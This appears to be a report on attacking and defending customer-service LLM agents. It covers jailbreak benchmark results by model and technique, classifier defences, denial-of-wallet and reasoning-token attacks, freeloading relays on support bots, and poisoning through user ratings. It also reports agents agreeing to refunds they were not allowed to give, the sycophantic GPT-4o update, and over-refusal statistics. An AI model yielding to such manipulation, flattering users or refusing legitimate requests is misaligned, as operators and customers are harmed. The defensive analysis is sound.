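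The Air Canada case differs from the one-dollar car because it required reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. Someone who has just told a bot to agree with everything would find it very hard to claim that he believed it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the wrong answer may not have come from an LLM. The decision still suggests that operators face more legal risk from customers who trust the bot than from pranksters. Attackers can cost an operator a lot of money, however, when the agent can issue refunds.

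### Customers who want something for nothing

Zhang tested how readily agents grant such requests. The benchmark covers ten kinds of customer service, with ten hostile messages for each. In each test, a model received a service agent's system prompt and one of the messages, then wrote a single reply. The models were DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored each reply from 0 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full agreement and execution). Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. A 4 meant the agent agreed to the request but said it lacked the authority or access to carry it out.

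Attempts succeeded most often against airline agents, at a rate of about 56%. The rate was about 28% for hotel front desks, 13–17% for banks, car dealers and electronics retailers, and 2–6% for housing, health-care and second-hand-marketplace agents. The next table gives the success rates by model, statistically adjusted for the type of service and the judge.

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
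|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

The average is about 16%. GPT-5 broke its rules more than twice as often as GPT-4o, the older model from the same provider, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent more resistant. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Zhang treated each judgment as independent even though five models answered the same message and two judges scored every answer.

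Zhang also sorted the messages by technique.

| Technique | What the message does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces for the agent to combine | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds nonsense text, a link or pressure to the request | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims a position of authority or gives the agent a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in a code or odd formatting | 12.3% |
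| Instruction manipulation | Tells the agent to drop its rules | 10.2% |

The crudest approach, telling the agent to forget its rules, worked least often, perhaps because providers train against it most. The suffixes seem to be handwritten, so their 19.3% is weak evidence about suffixes optimised by a program, as the 2019 triggers were.

Zhang reports that both judges rank the techniques in the same order in the adjusted results. The statistical model guarantees this because it allows one judge to be stricter overall but not stricter about a particular technique. The unadjusted rates are better evidence of whether the judges agree. Their rank correlation is 0.90, about what swapping two adjacent techniques in a ranking of five would produce.

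A more serious problem with the comparison between services is that attackers in the sample messages ask airlines for refunds and waived fares, but mostly ask the health-care portal for medical records. Models are trained heavily to protect personal data and very little to protect an airline's profits, so the gap may reflect the type of request more than the industry. The system prompts also differ. The online shop's prompt explicitly forbids the agent to invent discounts or act on encoded instructions, but the airline's doesn't.

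The airline agent also had instructions to follow all airline policies, but its prompt didn't contain them. It had to offer goodwill "only within caps" without knowing the caps. A human clerk with those instructions might give away some fares too. Zhang had no comparison group of customers who asked politely for the same things, so the results don't show how much the agent would have given away without the techniques.

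None of the agents had tools, so even an agent that scored 5 had only made a promise, and no money moved. Testing only the first reply could have made the agents look weaker or stronger than they are, because some might have asked for proof on the next turn and others might have given in after more argument. The Claude judge sometimes refused to rate messages with encoded requests, and the paper contradicts itself about how those missing scores were handled. The main text says that Zhang filled them in by hand, but the appendix says that the analysis left them out. In the example given, the tested agent had refused, so leaving out such cases would make obfuscation look more effective than it was.

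The benchmark is weak as a ranking of industries, but it does show that capable models from 2025, given brief and friendly system prompts, agreed to a fair share of requests that no company would want granted. An agent that refused every refund would have had the best score, because the benchmark didn't measure how often models turned down legitimate requests.

### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can check messages and replies without also having to serve the customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results for such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model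 writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

Anthropic let outside testers attack a prototype for more than 3,000 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated attacks. In a public trial of this approach in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

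*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, whose classifier reads a reply together with the question. This helps against attacks in which the question and reply each look innocent separately. To save computing, a very lightweight check that uses the model's own internal calculations screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more computing.

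| | No classifiers | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 86% | 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless traffic refused | (baseline) | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Added computing | None | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first two attack figures come from generated attacks and the third from human testers, so they don't form a trend. The fall in wrongful refusals is easier to interpret. Out of 100,000 harmless conversations, the older version would refuse about 380 more than an unprotected model, and the newer one would block about 50.

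These systems guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but their protection against other harms is much weaker. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that breaking one model's defences took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

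An operator could write its own constitution about discounts and swearing. It would probably work well for swearing, but judging discounts requires account records that show what the customer paid and which exceptions apply, and a text classifier doesn't have access to them.

Filters that judge requests by their wording also block legitimate ones. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made to language models while defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them outright. Requests that contained words associated with attacks were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students explained their role. Bank customers reporting fraud would face the same difficulty, since they have to describe what the fraudster did. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced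 an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

### When an update weakens the model

Even an operator that tests its agent thoroughly depends on a model that the provider replaces every few months. The new model is often more resistant to attack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

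The next release was in some ways less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, OpenAI states that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The models presumably now refuse a wider range of requests, which would offset the weakness but cause more false refusals. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated.

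OpenAI had already found a similar setback in GPT-5.2 Instant, which resisted a set of known jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. The slower "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor. Some of the apparent failures were mistakes by the automatic grader, but the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on requests about illicit activities.

High-risk requests are very different from refund requests, and a model could get better at refusing one while getting worse at refusing the other. An operator should therefore keep its own set of hostile messages and test every new model on them before switching. If the contract allows, it can stay on the old version until the new one passes.

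### Refund caps and other limits in code

Training and classifiers reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. A limit in ordinary program code reduces what the attacker gets when it does. If *N* attempts each succeed with probability *q* and a success costs the operator *L* on average, the expected loss is

*N* · *q* · *L*

Suppose an airline's agent can issue refunds and receives 1,000 fraudulent requests a month, averaging $300. At the 16% success rate from Zhang's benchmark, the airline would lose $48,000 a month. With a much better model that halved the success rate, it would still lose $24,000. If the refund software instead sent any request above $25 to staff for approval, the loss with the original model would be at most $4,000, plus any fraud that staff approved.

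The cap holds because the software compares the requested sum with a fixed number and never reads the customer's argument. Even a customer who has convinced the agent that he is the airline's regional manager can't get a larger sum approved. Each customer also needs a total limit, or a successful attacker will collect $25 many times. With *K* accounts and a total of *c* for each, the operator can't lose more than *K* · *c*, even if every attempt succeeds. The attacker can then gain more only by obtaining more accounts, which an airline can make difficult by requiring a paid booking for each.

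Such a limit works only if it relies on data the agent can't enter or change. If the refund tool takes a booking number and the software looks up the price paid, any earlier refunds and the signed-in customer, the agent can get little wrong. If the tool lets the agent fill in the price or tick a "manager approved" box, the decision again depends on what is said in the conversation. Li and colleagues' voice-agent tests illustrate both cases. The query layer stopped callers from passing as someone else, but some still obtained powers they should not have had.

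Planted instructions call for a further restriction, because the user may be allowed to take the action the attacker wants. Once the agent has read a stranger's text, the software can stop it from making payments or sending data, or ask the user to confirm first. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, describes a stricter design in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary code checks what each step may do with the information. In a standard test, this design completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

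Limits on an agent also inconvenience honest customers. Somebody with a valid claim for $300 has to wait for a human, and a cautious operator may find that its agent hands staff most of the work it was bought to do. Attackers can persuade staff too, but they can't try a thousand wordings on them in an afternoon.

A cap also doesn't control what the chatbot says. Even perfect controls on payments wouldn't have kept the DPD chatbot's poem out of the newspapers. Air Canada did apply its real policy and refuse Moffatt's refund, but it lost the case because of what its chatbot had promised. To prevent that, the operator can have the software insert the approved text of a policy or a price, so that the model chooses which passage to show but doesn't write it. A link to the right page may not be enough. Air Canada's bot had provided one, and the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known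 that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't.

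## Traffic that runs up the operator's bill, 2008 to 2026

An agent costs its operator money every time it replies, even if it never breaks a rule. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker sends messages to run up that cost. The messages may be polite and the agent's answers correct, so the operator may notice nothing until the bill arrives.

### From cloud computing to chatbots

The idea of using hostile traffic to run up an operator's bill is older than LLM-based agents. In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security specialist at the computer company Unisys, called it "economic denial of sustainability". Companies had begun to rent computing power from firms such as Amazon and pay for what they used. A website could add rented machines to handle a flood of hostile requests instead of collapsing, but its owner had to pay for them. Hoff described such attacks as "death by a thousand cuts", in a passage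 that Ramasubramanian (2010) quoted on a mailing list for network engineers. The requests look legitimate and may arrive at a normal-looking rate.

Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, put the idea to an online forum on cloud computing, where several readers replied that the problem was old. One recalled that hackers used to punish companies for bad support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. Another compared it to click fraud, in which somebody clicks on a company's advertisements to waste its money. This reader added that victims of click fraud lose only what they have prepaid, whereas Amazon's customers presumably could not set such a limit. Hoff agreed that the attack wasn't particularly new, but said that most businesses lacked the means to detect it that companies like Yahoo and eBay had.

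*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack under its present name for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a small program each time a request arrives and charges for each run. The paper used simulations to show how much damage the attack could do. Few researchers took up the subject, and the literature search for *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) found only 30 different records.

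OWASP's early guidance on LLM applications covered denial of service, which its 2025 list widened to "unbounded consumption", according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies to any application that lets users make a model do excessive, uncontrolled work. The entry lists denial of wallet, floods of requests, oversized inputs and unusually demanding questions. It also includes model extraction, because copying a model requires many queries. Its 15 recommended measures include request quotas, but none is explicitly a spending cap, and quotas limit spending poorly when one request can cost twenty times as much as another.

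The next edition of the list is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, the entry now centres on the gap between the attacker's costs and the victim's, and on attacks that drain reasoning models. The higher rank doesn't show how much money operators are losing.

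### What a message costs

Under per-token billing, the operator pays

requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A turn in a support conversation might use 2,500 input tokens, most of them system prompt, history and retrieved text, and 250 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would cost $0.0075. If somebody pastes in a computer program and asks the agent to rewrite it, the turn might use 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens and cost $0.028, or 3.7 times as much.

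In the earlier example of a long conversation, with a 1,500-token system prompt, 50-token messages and 150-token replies, resending the history brings the input for *n* turns to

100*n*² + 1,450*n*

tokens. From the fifteenth turn on, the squared term is the larger of the two. Forty turns in one conversation cost about 50 cents at the prices above, compared with 26 cents for the same forty turns spread over four conversations. An attacker who wants to waste tokens should therefore keep talking, unless the software cuts off old history.

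Per-conversation billing reverses this advice. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation, and Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at a list price of $2 per conversation. At Salesforce's price, 10,000 one-line conversations cost the operator $20,000, while the tokens for 10,000 ordinary turns cost $75. List prices change and large customers negotiate, but short spam remains the expensive kind under any contract that charges for every conversation.

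### Large numbers of ordinary messages

The simplest way to run up a token bill is to have a script pose as a customer and send ordinary questions. A script that sends one every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day, which costs the operator $64.80. A hundred such scripts cost nearly $6,500 a day. The messages need not look suspicious, so a content filter won't help, and the operator depends on bot detection.

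Senders can run up the bill without meaning to. In the email challenge that Willison described, every prompt injection attempt failed, but the organiser still had to pay for the agent to read them.

### Inputs built to be expensive

An attacker can also send fewer messages and make each one cost more. In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. They work because two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computing, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains. With text, one reason is that a common word may be a single token, while a misspelling of the same length may take several.

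*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language models whose internals the attacker could see. On a commercial translation service, a single input increased the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Because the operator pays by the token, the provider bears the cost of the extra electricity, and the operator's bill rises only if the attack also adds tokens.

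Some later attacks made small changes to a sentence to delay the token that ends a translation model's output, so the translation ran on towards the maximum length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, divide such attacks by the text they produce. In "overthinking", the model stays on the task but writes far more than it needs to. In "unbounded drift", it loses track of the task and often repeats itself. They note that most of the research, especially on drift, assumes access to the model's internals, which a customer using a chat window doesn't have.

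Reasoning models gave attackers a better target. They write hidden reasoning before they answer, the provider bills it as output, and the model determines its length. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated puzzles in web pages and documents that a model would read. The model worked through the puzzles in its hidden reasoning, then gave the customer a correct answer that didn't mention them.

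The attack multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 46 on questions about short passages and by up to 13 on questions about current facts. If a question normally takes 500 reasoning tokens, a 46-fold increase raises their cost from half a cent to 23 cents. The three models tested used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple logic puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the problems people find hard aren't necessarily the expensive ones. An agent that reads only its operator's documents is safe from planted puzzles, although a user can still type one in.

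In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The shortest version averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 output tokens, a ratio of about 287. That ratio overstates the effect on an operator's bill, because the operator also pays for its system prompt and other input each time. With 2,500 input tokens in total, such a turn would cost 17.6 cents, 23 times as much as an ordinary one. Competition mathematics problems not designed as attacks produced 11,926 output tokens in the same tests.

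The researchers also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. They started with simple factual questions, replaced a tenth of them with their puzzles, and varied the maximum response length.

| Maximum response | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | With 10% hostile requests | Computing time spent on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
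| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

Ordinary throughput falls by 28.5% at the lowest cap and 49.8% at the highest. Replacing a tenth of the requests would alone lower it by about 10%, and the length of the responses to the puzzles accounts for the rest. The last two columns don't quite agree, because puzzles that take 64.3% of the server's time at the highest cap should lower ordinary throughput by about as much, not by 49.8%. The remaining questions may have been quicker to answer than the ones the researchers replaced. The cap still has a clear effect, since the attack's share of computing time more than doubles between the lowest cap and the highest.

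### Tool results that the operator pays for again

Agents that use tools have a further weakness, because the software usually keeps each tool's result in the history and sends it again with every later call to the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied what happens when one of those tools is hostile and returns plausible but padded results. If the first input has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* calls consume

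*NP* + *T* · *N*(*N* − 1)/2

input tokens, ignoring everything else that is added to the history. With *P* = 1,500 and *T* = 5,000, twenty calls consume 980,000 tokens, which cost $1.96. The tool has returned only 100,000 tokens, but the operator has paid for most of them many times over.

In 243 test runs across six families of models, the largest total input for a session was 14,293 times the input of its first call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents. A shop's customer normally can't mount this attack because it requires control of a tool, but a tool that accidentally returns very long results has the same effect.

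Deleting old results keeps the bill down, but agents then fail most tasks that depend on those results. They completed only two of 12 such tasks when the software deleted the history. When it compressed the history instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with another. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21–36%.

Researchers measure amplification against such different baselines that the multiples can't be ranked.

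| Attack | What increased | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples | Energy and time | About 30 times | Ordinary inputs |
| Planted puzzles (Kumar and colleagues) | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46 times | The same question with an unaltered source |
| Short puzzles (Liu and colleagues) | Output tokens | About 287 times | The puzzle's own length |
| Short puzzles (Liu and colleagues) | Output tokens | 6–7 times | Harmless queries |
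| Padded tool results (Zhang, Xia and colleagues) | Input tokens in a session | Up to 14,293 times | The first call's input |

### Support bots as free coding assistants

Some people run up an operator's bill only because they want free use of an LLM. In March 2026, a viral post appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant, writing a computer program. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reported in April that, according to a Chipotle spokeswoman, the post "was Photoshopped" and Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use.

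*Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026), published on the news site Gizmodo in June, gave a different account. Developers had found in March that Pepper would answer programming questions. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Chipotle's software communicated with the chatbot and built a relay that let other programs use Pepper as a free LLM. Rob Dezendorf, a developer in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to a coding tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its system to stop this.

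The accounts are partly compatible, since the March image could have been fake even if Pepper could write code. But the company also denied that Pepper could write code, which the relay would have required. Wright does not describe testing the relay independently, and traces Pepper to an older conversation system called Amelia without explaining how Pepper came to write new code. Still, the published software and Chipotle's later fix make it likely that Pepper gave access to an LLM at some point. Neither account gives a figure for the cost of the traffic.

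The evidence about Amazon is better. Users persuaded its customer-service bot to write code and supply a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO's journalists reproduced the misuse. Fast Company reports that Reddit users discovered in late 2025 that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, ran on Anthropic's Claude. They claimed to have got past its simple keyword filter and used it as a general assistant. There is almost no evidence for a later claim that McDonald's support bot would debug programs. The posts all relied on the same image, and an unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the misuse.

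Lawyers Wright interviewed thought using a public support bot for other work was unlikely to count as criminal hacking in the United States. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, thought Chipotle might have a claim for breach of its terms of use but would struggle to show how much it had lost. She saw more risk in Dezendorf's invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots, because it could help to prove intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Dezendorf told Wright that it was "definitely not legal".

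Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO, estimates that an ordinary support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a freeloader's coding request more than 2,000, which he calls roughly a tenfold increase in cost. His estimate seems to leave out most of the input. If both requests have 2,500 input tokens, ten times as much output makes the coding request only four times as expensive. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst also quoted by CIO, estimates that 5–8% of traffic can consume a quarter or more of the budget. At the costs used above, $0.0075 for a support exchange and $0.028 for a coding request, coding requests would take 16% of the budget at 5% of traffic and nearly 25% at 8%.

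Gogia's estimate is therefore plausible, but a quarter of the bill is a small sum. For an operator with 100,000 turns a month, coding requests at 8% of traffic would cost $224. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group also pointed out to CIO that people can get coding help from free versions of ChatGPT and its rivals. Kale replied that the free services have limits that company chatbots often lack.

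### Resold tokens and stolen keys

Resellers automate their requests to chatbots, so they can send far more than a person typing. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* describes businesses that sell access to leading models at a tenth of the normal price because they obtain the tokens by fraud. They use up the free credits on new accounts, leave bills unpaid or reverse their payments. They also send their customers' requests around the clock through poorly protected support chatbots, whose operators pay the bill. Hackaday does not estimate how much of the trade relies on chatbots.

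Figures from the payments industry are more about AI companies than ordinary operators. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026) reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people who open several accounts. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells tools against such abuse. A shop that lets anyone chat without an account doesn't have even a sign-up form as a small obstacle.

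A thief can skip the chat window by stealing an API key, the secret code that identifies the operator's software to the provider. The thief's requests then bypass the software that applies the operator's system prompt, filters and message limits, so only limits on the operator's account with the provider still apply. ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), an automated summary of a ZDNet article, cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that such theft could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. It also mentions criminals getting access at discounts of up to 97%.

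The Sysdig figure is a worst case, and it comes from a company that sells protection. But a stolen key plainly poses a larger risk than one person at a chat window. A script that sent a Pepper-style coding request every ten seconds would cost the operator $242 a day at $0.028 per request. To guard against key theft, the operator has to keep its key on its own server, out of the web page and the mobile app, and replace it promptly if it leaks.

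### Caps and budgets

Capping the length of replies limits the cost of each turn. With a cap of 500 tokens, the coding request that cost 2.8 cents would cost at most 1.3 cents. But the user can ask for the rest of the program, and the operator then pays for the input again. Four replies of 500 tokens would cost at least 5.2 cents, nearly twice as much as one long reply. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the whole conversation.

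With a reasoning model, the cap has to cover the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. Kumar and colleagues mention that if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the operator may pay for an empty reply. Liu and colleagues object that low caps cut off legitimate long answers. This is a serious drawback for a general assistant, but a bank's customers rarely need an answer of 4,000 tokens.

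A budget for each session counts input and output together. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared a fixed budget of 10 cents with one that released more money when the agent showed progress. Agents completed 13 of 24 tasks under the fixed budget and 22 under the flexible one, which never cut off a task before it was finished. The tests used one model and tasks whose results a program could check. In a support conversation, a successful order look-up might count as progress, but a customer who needs several attempts to explain a problem could appear to be making none.

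An operator can also cap its total daily spending. The cap limits the loss even if an attacker gets past every other control, but it lets the attacker shut the agent down by using up the money. At $0.028 per request, exhausting a $500 daily budget takes about 17,900 requests. Budgets for individual accounts reduce this danger if accounts are hard to obtain. One participant in the 2009 forum had already concluded that the problem "really comes down to identity". Alternatively, the agent can fall back on an intent classifier and prewritten replies when the money runs out, so that customers can still check a balance or report a lost card.

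Spending limits are useful even without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which LLM agents overran their budgets. A program that keeps retrying a failed request may spend only a few cents each time, but the total can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection includes only projects where somebody reported such a failure, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. Most agent frameworks and tools in use may well lack protection, though. Zhang, Xia and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories containing code for servers and connections that link models to tools, and only 71 showed visible signs of any of the safeguards they were looking for.

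### Off-topic filters and cheaper models

An off-topic filter tries to stop a request before the main model processes it. It could catch the puzzles of Liu and colleagues more easily than the defences they tested, which checked for unnatural wording or signs that a user wanted to prolong the model's reasoning. Together, those defences flagged only 1.6% of the attacks. A bank's filter could reject a logic puzzle as unrelated to banking, without recognising it as an attack. Users can still disguise a request as a question about a product, as the Rufus case suggests.

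The filter also costs money, because it has to check every message. Let *f* be the share of messages that are off-topic, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *c* the cost of answering one. The filter saves money only if checking a message costs less than

*f* · *r* · *c*

With *f* = 5%, *r* = 90% and *c* = $0.028, the limit is $0.00126 per message, about a sixth of the cost of an ordinary turn. A small classifier could stay under it, but a second large model that reads the whole conversation could not. Gary Longsine of Intrinsic Security suggested to CIO that companies run the check in parallel with the main model to avoid delaying the customer. The main model then starts using tokens before the filter has finished, which reduces the saving.

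Mistakes are a more serious problem. In a month with 100,000 messages, the filter in this example would save $126 before its own running costs. If it wrongly refused 1% of legitimate messages, it would turn away 950 of them and save the operator about 13 cents for each one, a trade hardly any company would accept.

A cheaper model reduces the cost of every kind of traffic without refusing anyone. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those prices, the ordinary support turn that costs $0.0075 in the examples here would cost nearly $0.22. A weaker model is also less attractive to people who want free code, but it may answer difficult questions less well. An operator can send simple questions to the cheap model and difficult ones to the better model, although attackers can then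 make their questions look difficult.

Companies can also run a small model on their own hardware. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO that this option offers the most control but costs the most. The hardware costs the same however many questions arrive, so hostile traffic slows the service instead of raising the bill. Nader Henein of Gartner expects freeloaders to do little financial damage because he believes most large organisations either have unlimited-use contracts or run their models internally. Smaller operators that pay by the token don't have that protection.

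### When to leave freeloaders alone

*This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column written in response to CIO's report, argues that companies might do best to ignore a few stray coding requests. Its example is a customer who books a restaurant table for 12 and pastes in a long description of the guests' allergies and diets. Answering properly takes many tokens but might win the restaurant a loyal customer. A strict cap or an overly sensitive filter could block her message along with the coding requests.

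The arithmetic supports this view as long as people type the off-topic requests themselves. At 5% of 100,000 turns a month, those requests cost $140. But if a hundred developers used a relay to connect their coding tools to a support bot, and each tool sent 1,000 requests a day, the operator would lose $2,800 a day. If the operator pays per conversation, the loss could be far greater. An operator can afford to ignore freeloaders only if its software already caps the cost of each session and each day.

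## Poisoning through ratings, memory and documents, 2023 to 2026

Spending limits don't stop a message from changing what an agent later tells other customers. Operators can prevent the kind of retraining that people blamed for Tay by freezing the model, and a rented LLM normally stays the same between releases. But text from strangers still reaches the system through ratings, saved notes, imported documents and later rounds of training.

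| Route | Who can write to it | Who sees the effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | Anyone who can rate a reply | Every user of the next model | Restore the old model, remove the ratings, train again |
| Memory | The user, and anyone whose text the agent reads | Usually one user, or everyone if customers share a memory | Delete or restore the notes |
| Retrieval store | Staff, and outsiders whose reviews, posts or tickets it imports | Users whose questions bring up the document | Delete the document and update the search index |
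| Fine-tuning data | Customers whose chats the operator selects, and contractors | Every user of the fine-tuned model | Restore the old model, remove the examples, train again |
| The provider's web data | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Users of every agent built on the model | Train again without it, or hope that later training weakens it |

The training routes are the hardest to undo, because a model's parameters don't show which examples shaped them.

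### Two hundred ratings

Some providers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that people liked. In *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found a way for users to poison a model through these ratings, even though users can't write the replies themselves. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper.

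The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it produces the false one. One of the false claims described an invented animal called a "wag". The random choice matters because of how preference training works. It compares the new model's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x* with the old model's:

*r* = ln(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*))

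Training pushes *r* up for replies that people liked. Since no probability can exceed 1, *r* can't rise above −ln π₀. It can rise by at most 0.01 for a reply that the old model gave 99% of the time, and by at most 0.69 for one it gave half the time. It could rise further for a reply with a 1% chance, but the attacker would need about a hundred tries to see that reply once.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO, a method that learns from single ratings. The training set had 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 came from the attack and the rest from a public collection. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the wag in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it chose the false statement in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's messages had also included the target question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to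 80.7%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

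The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but in tests with up to 5,000 ratings it went back to its normal answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The appendix lists the same file of false statements for both training and testing, so the two-option scores may partly show that the model recognised sentences from its training.

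The researchers repeated the attack with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of replies. The effects they measured were far smaller, at about 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers, although they describe the effects as comparable.

The researchers built the rated conversations themselves rather than collecting them from real users. In a separate check that models would make the random choice, GPT-5 produced the attacker's sentence 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. At a rate of one half, an attacker would need about 400 conversations to collect 200 false replies. At ten seconds each, that would take 67 minutes, which one person could plausibly do. But a commercial provider may discard suspicious ratings, give the rest little weight and test the new model before release, and the experiment included none of those steps. It makes a good case that ratings can carry false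 claims into a model, but it is weak evidence that one user could do this to ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Ratings can also shift a model's behavior for everyone without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward signal, a score that training tries to increase. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. It did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

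Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which a model that had learned to earn approval would naturally do well.

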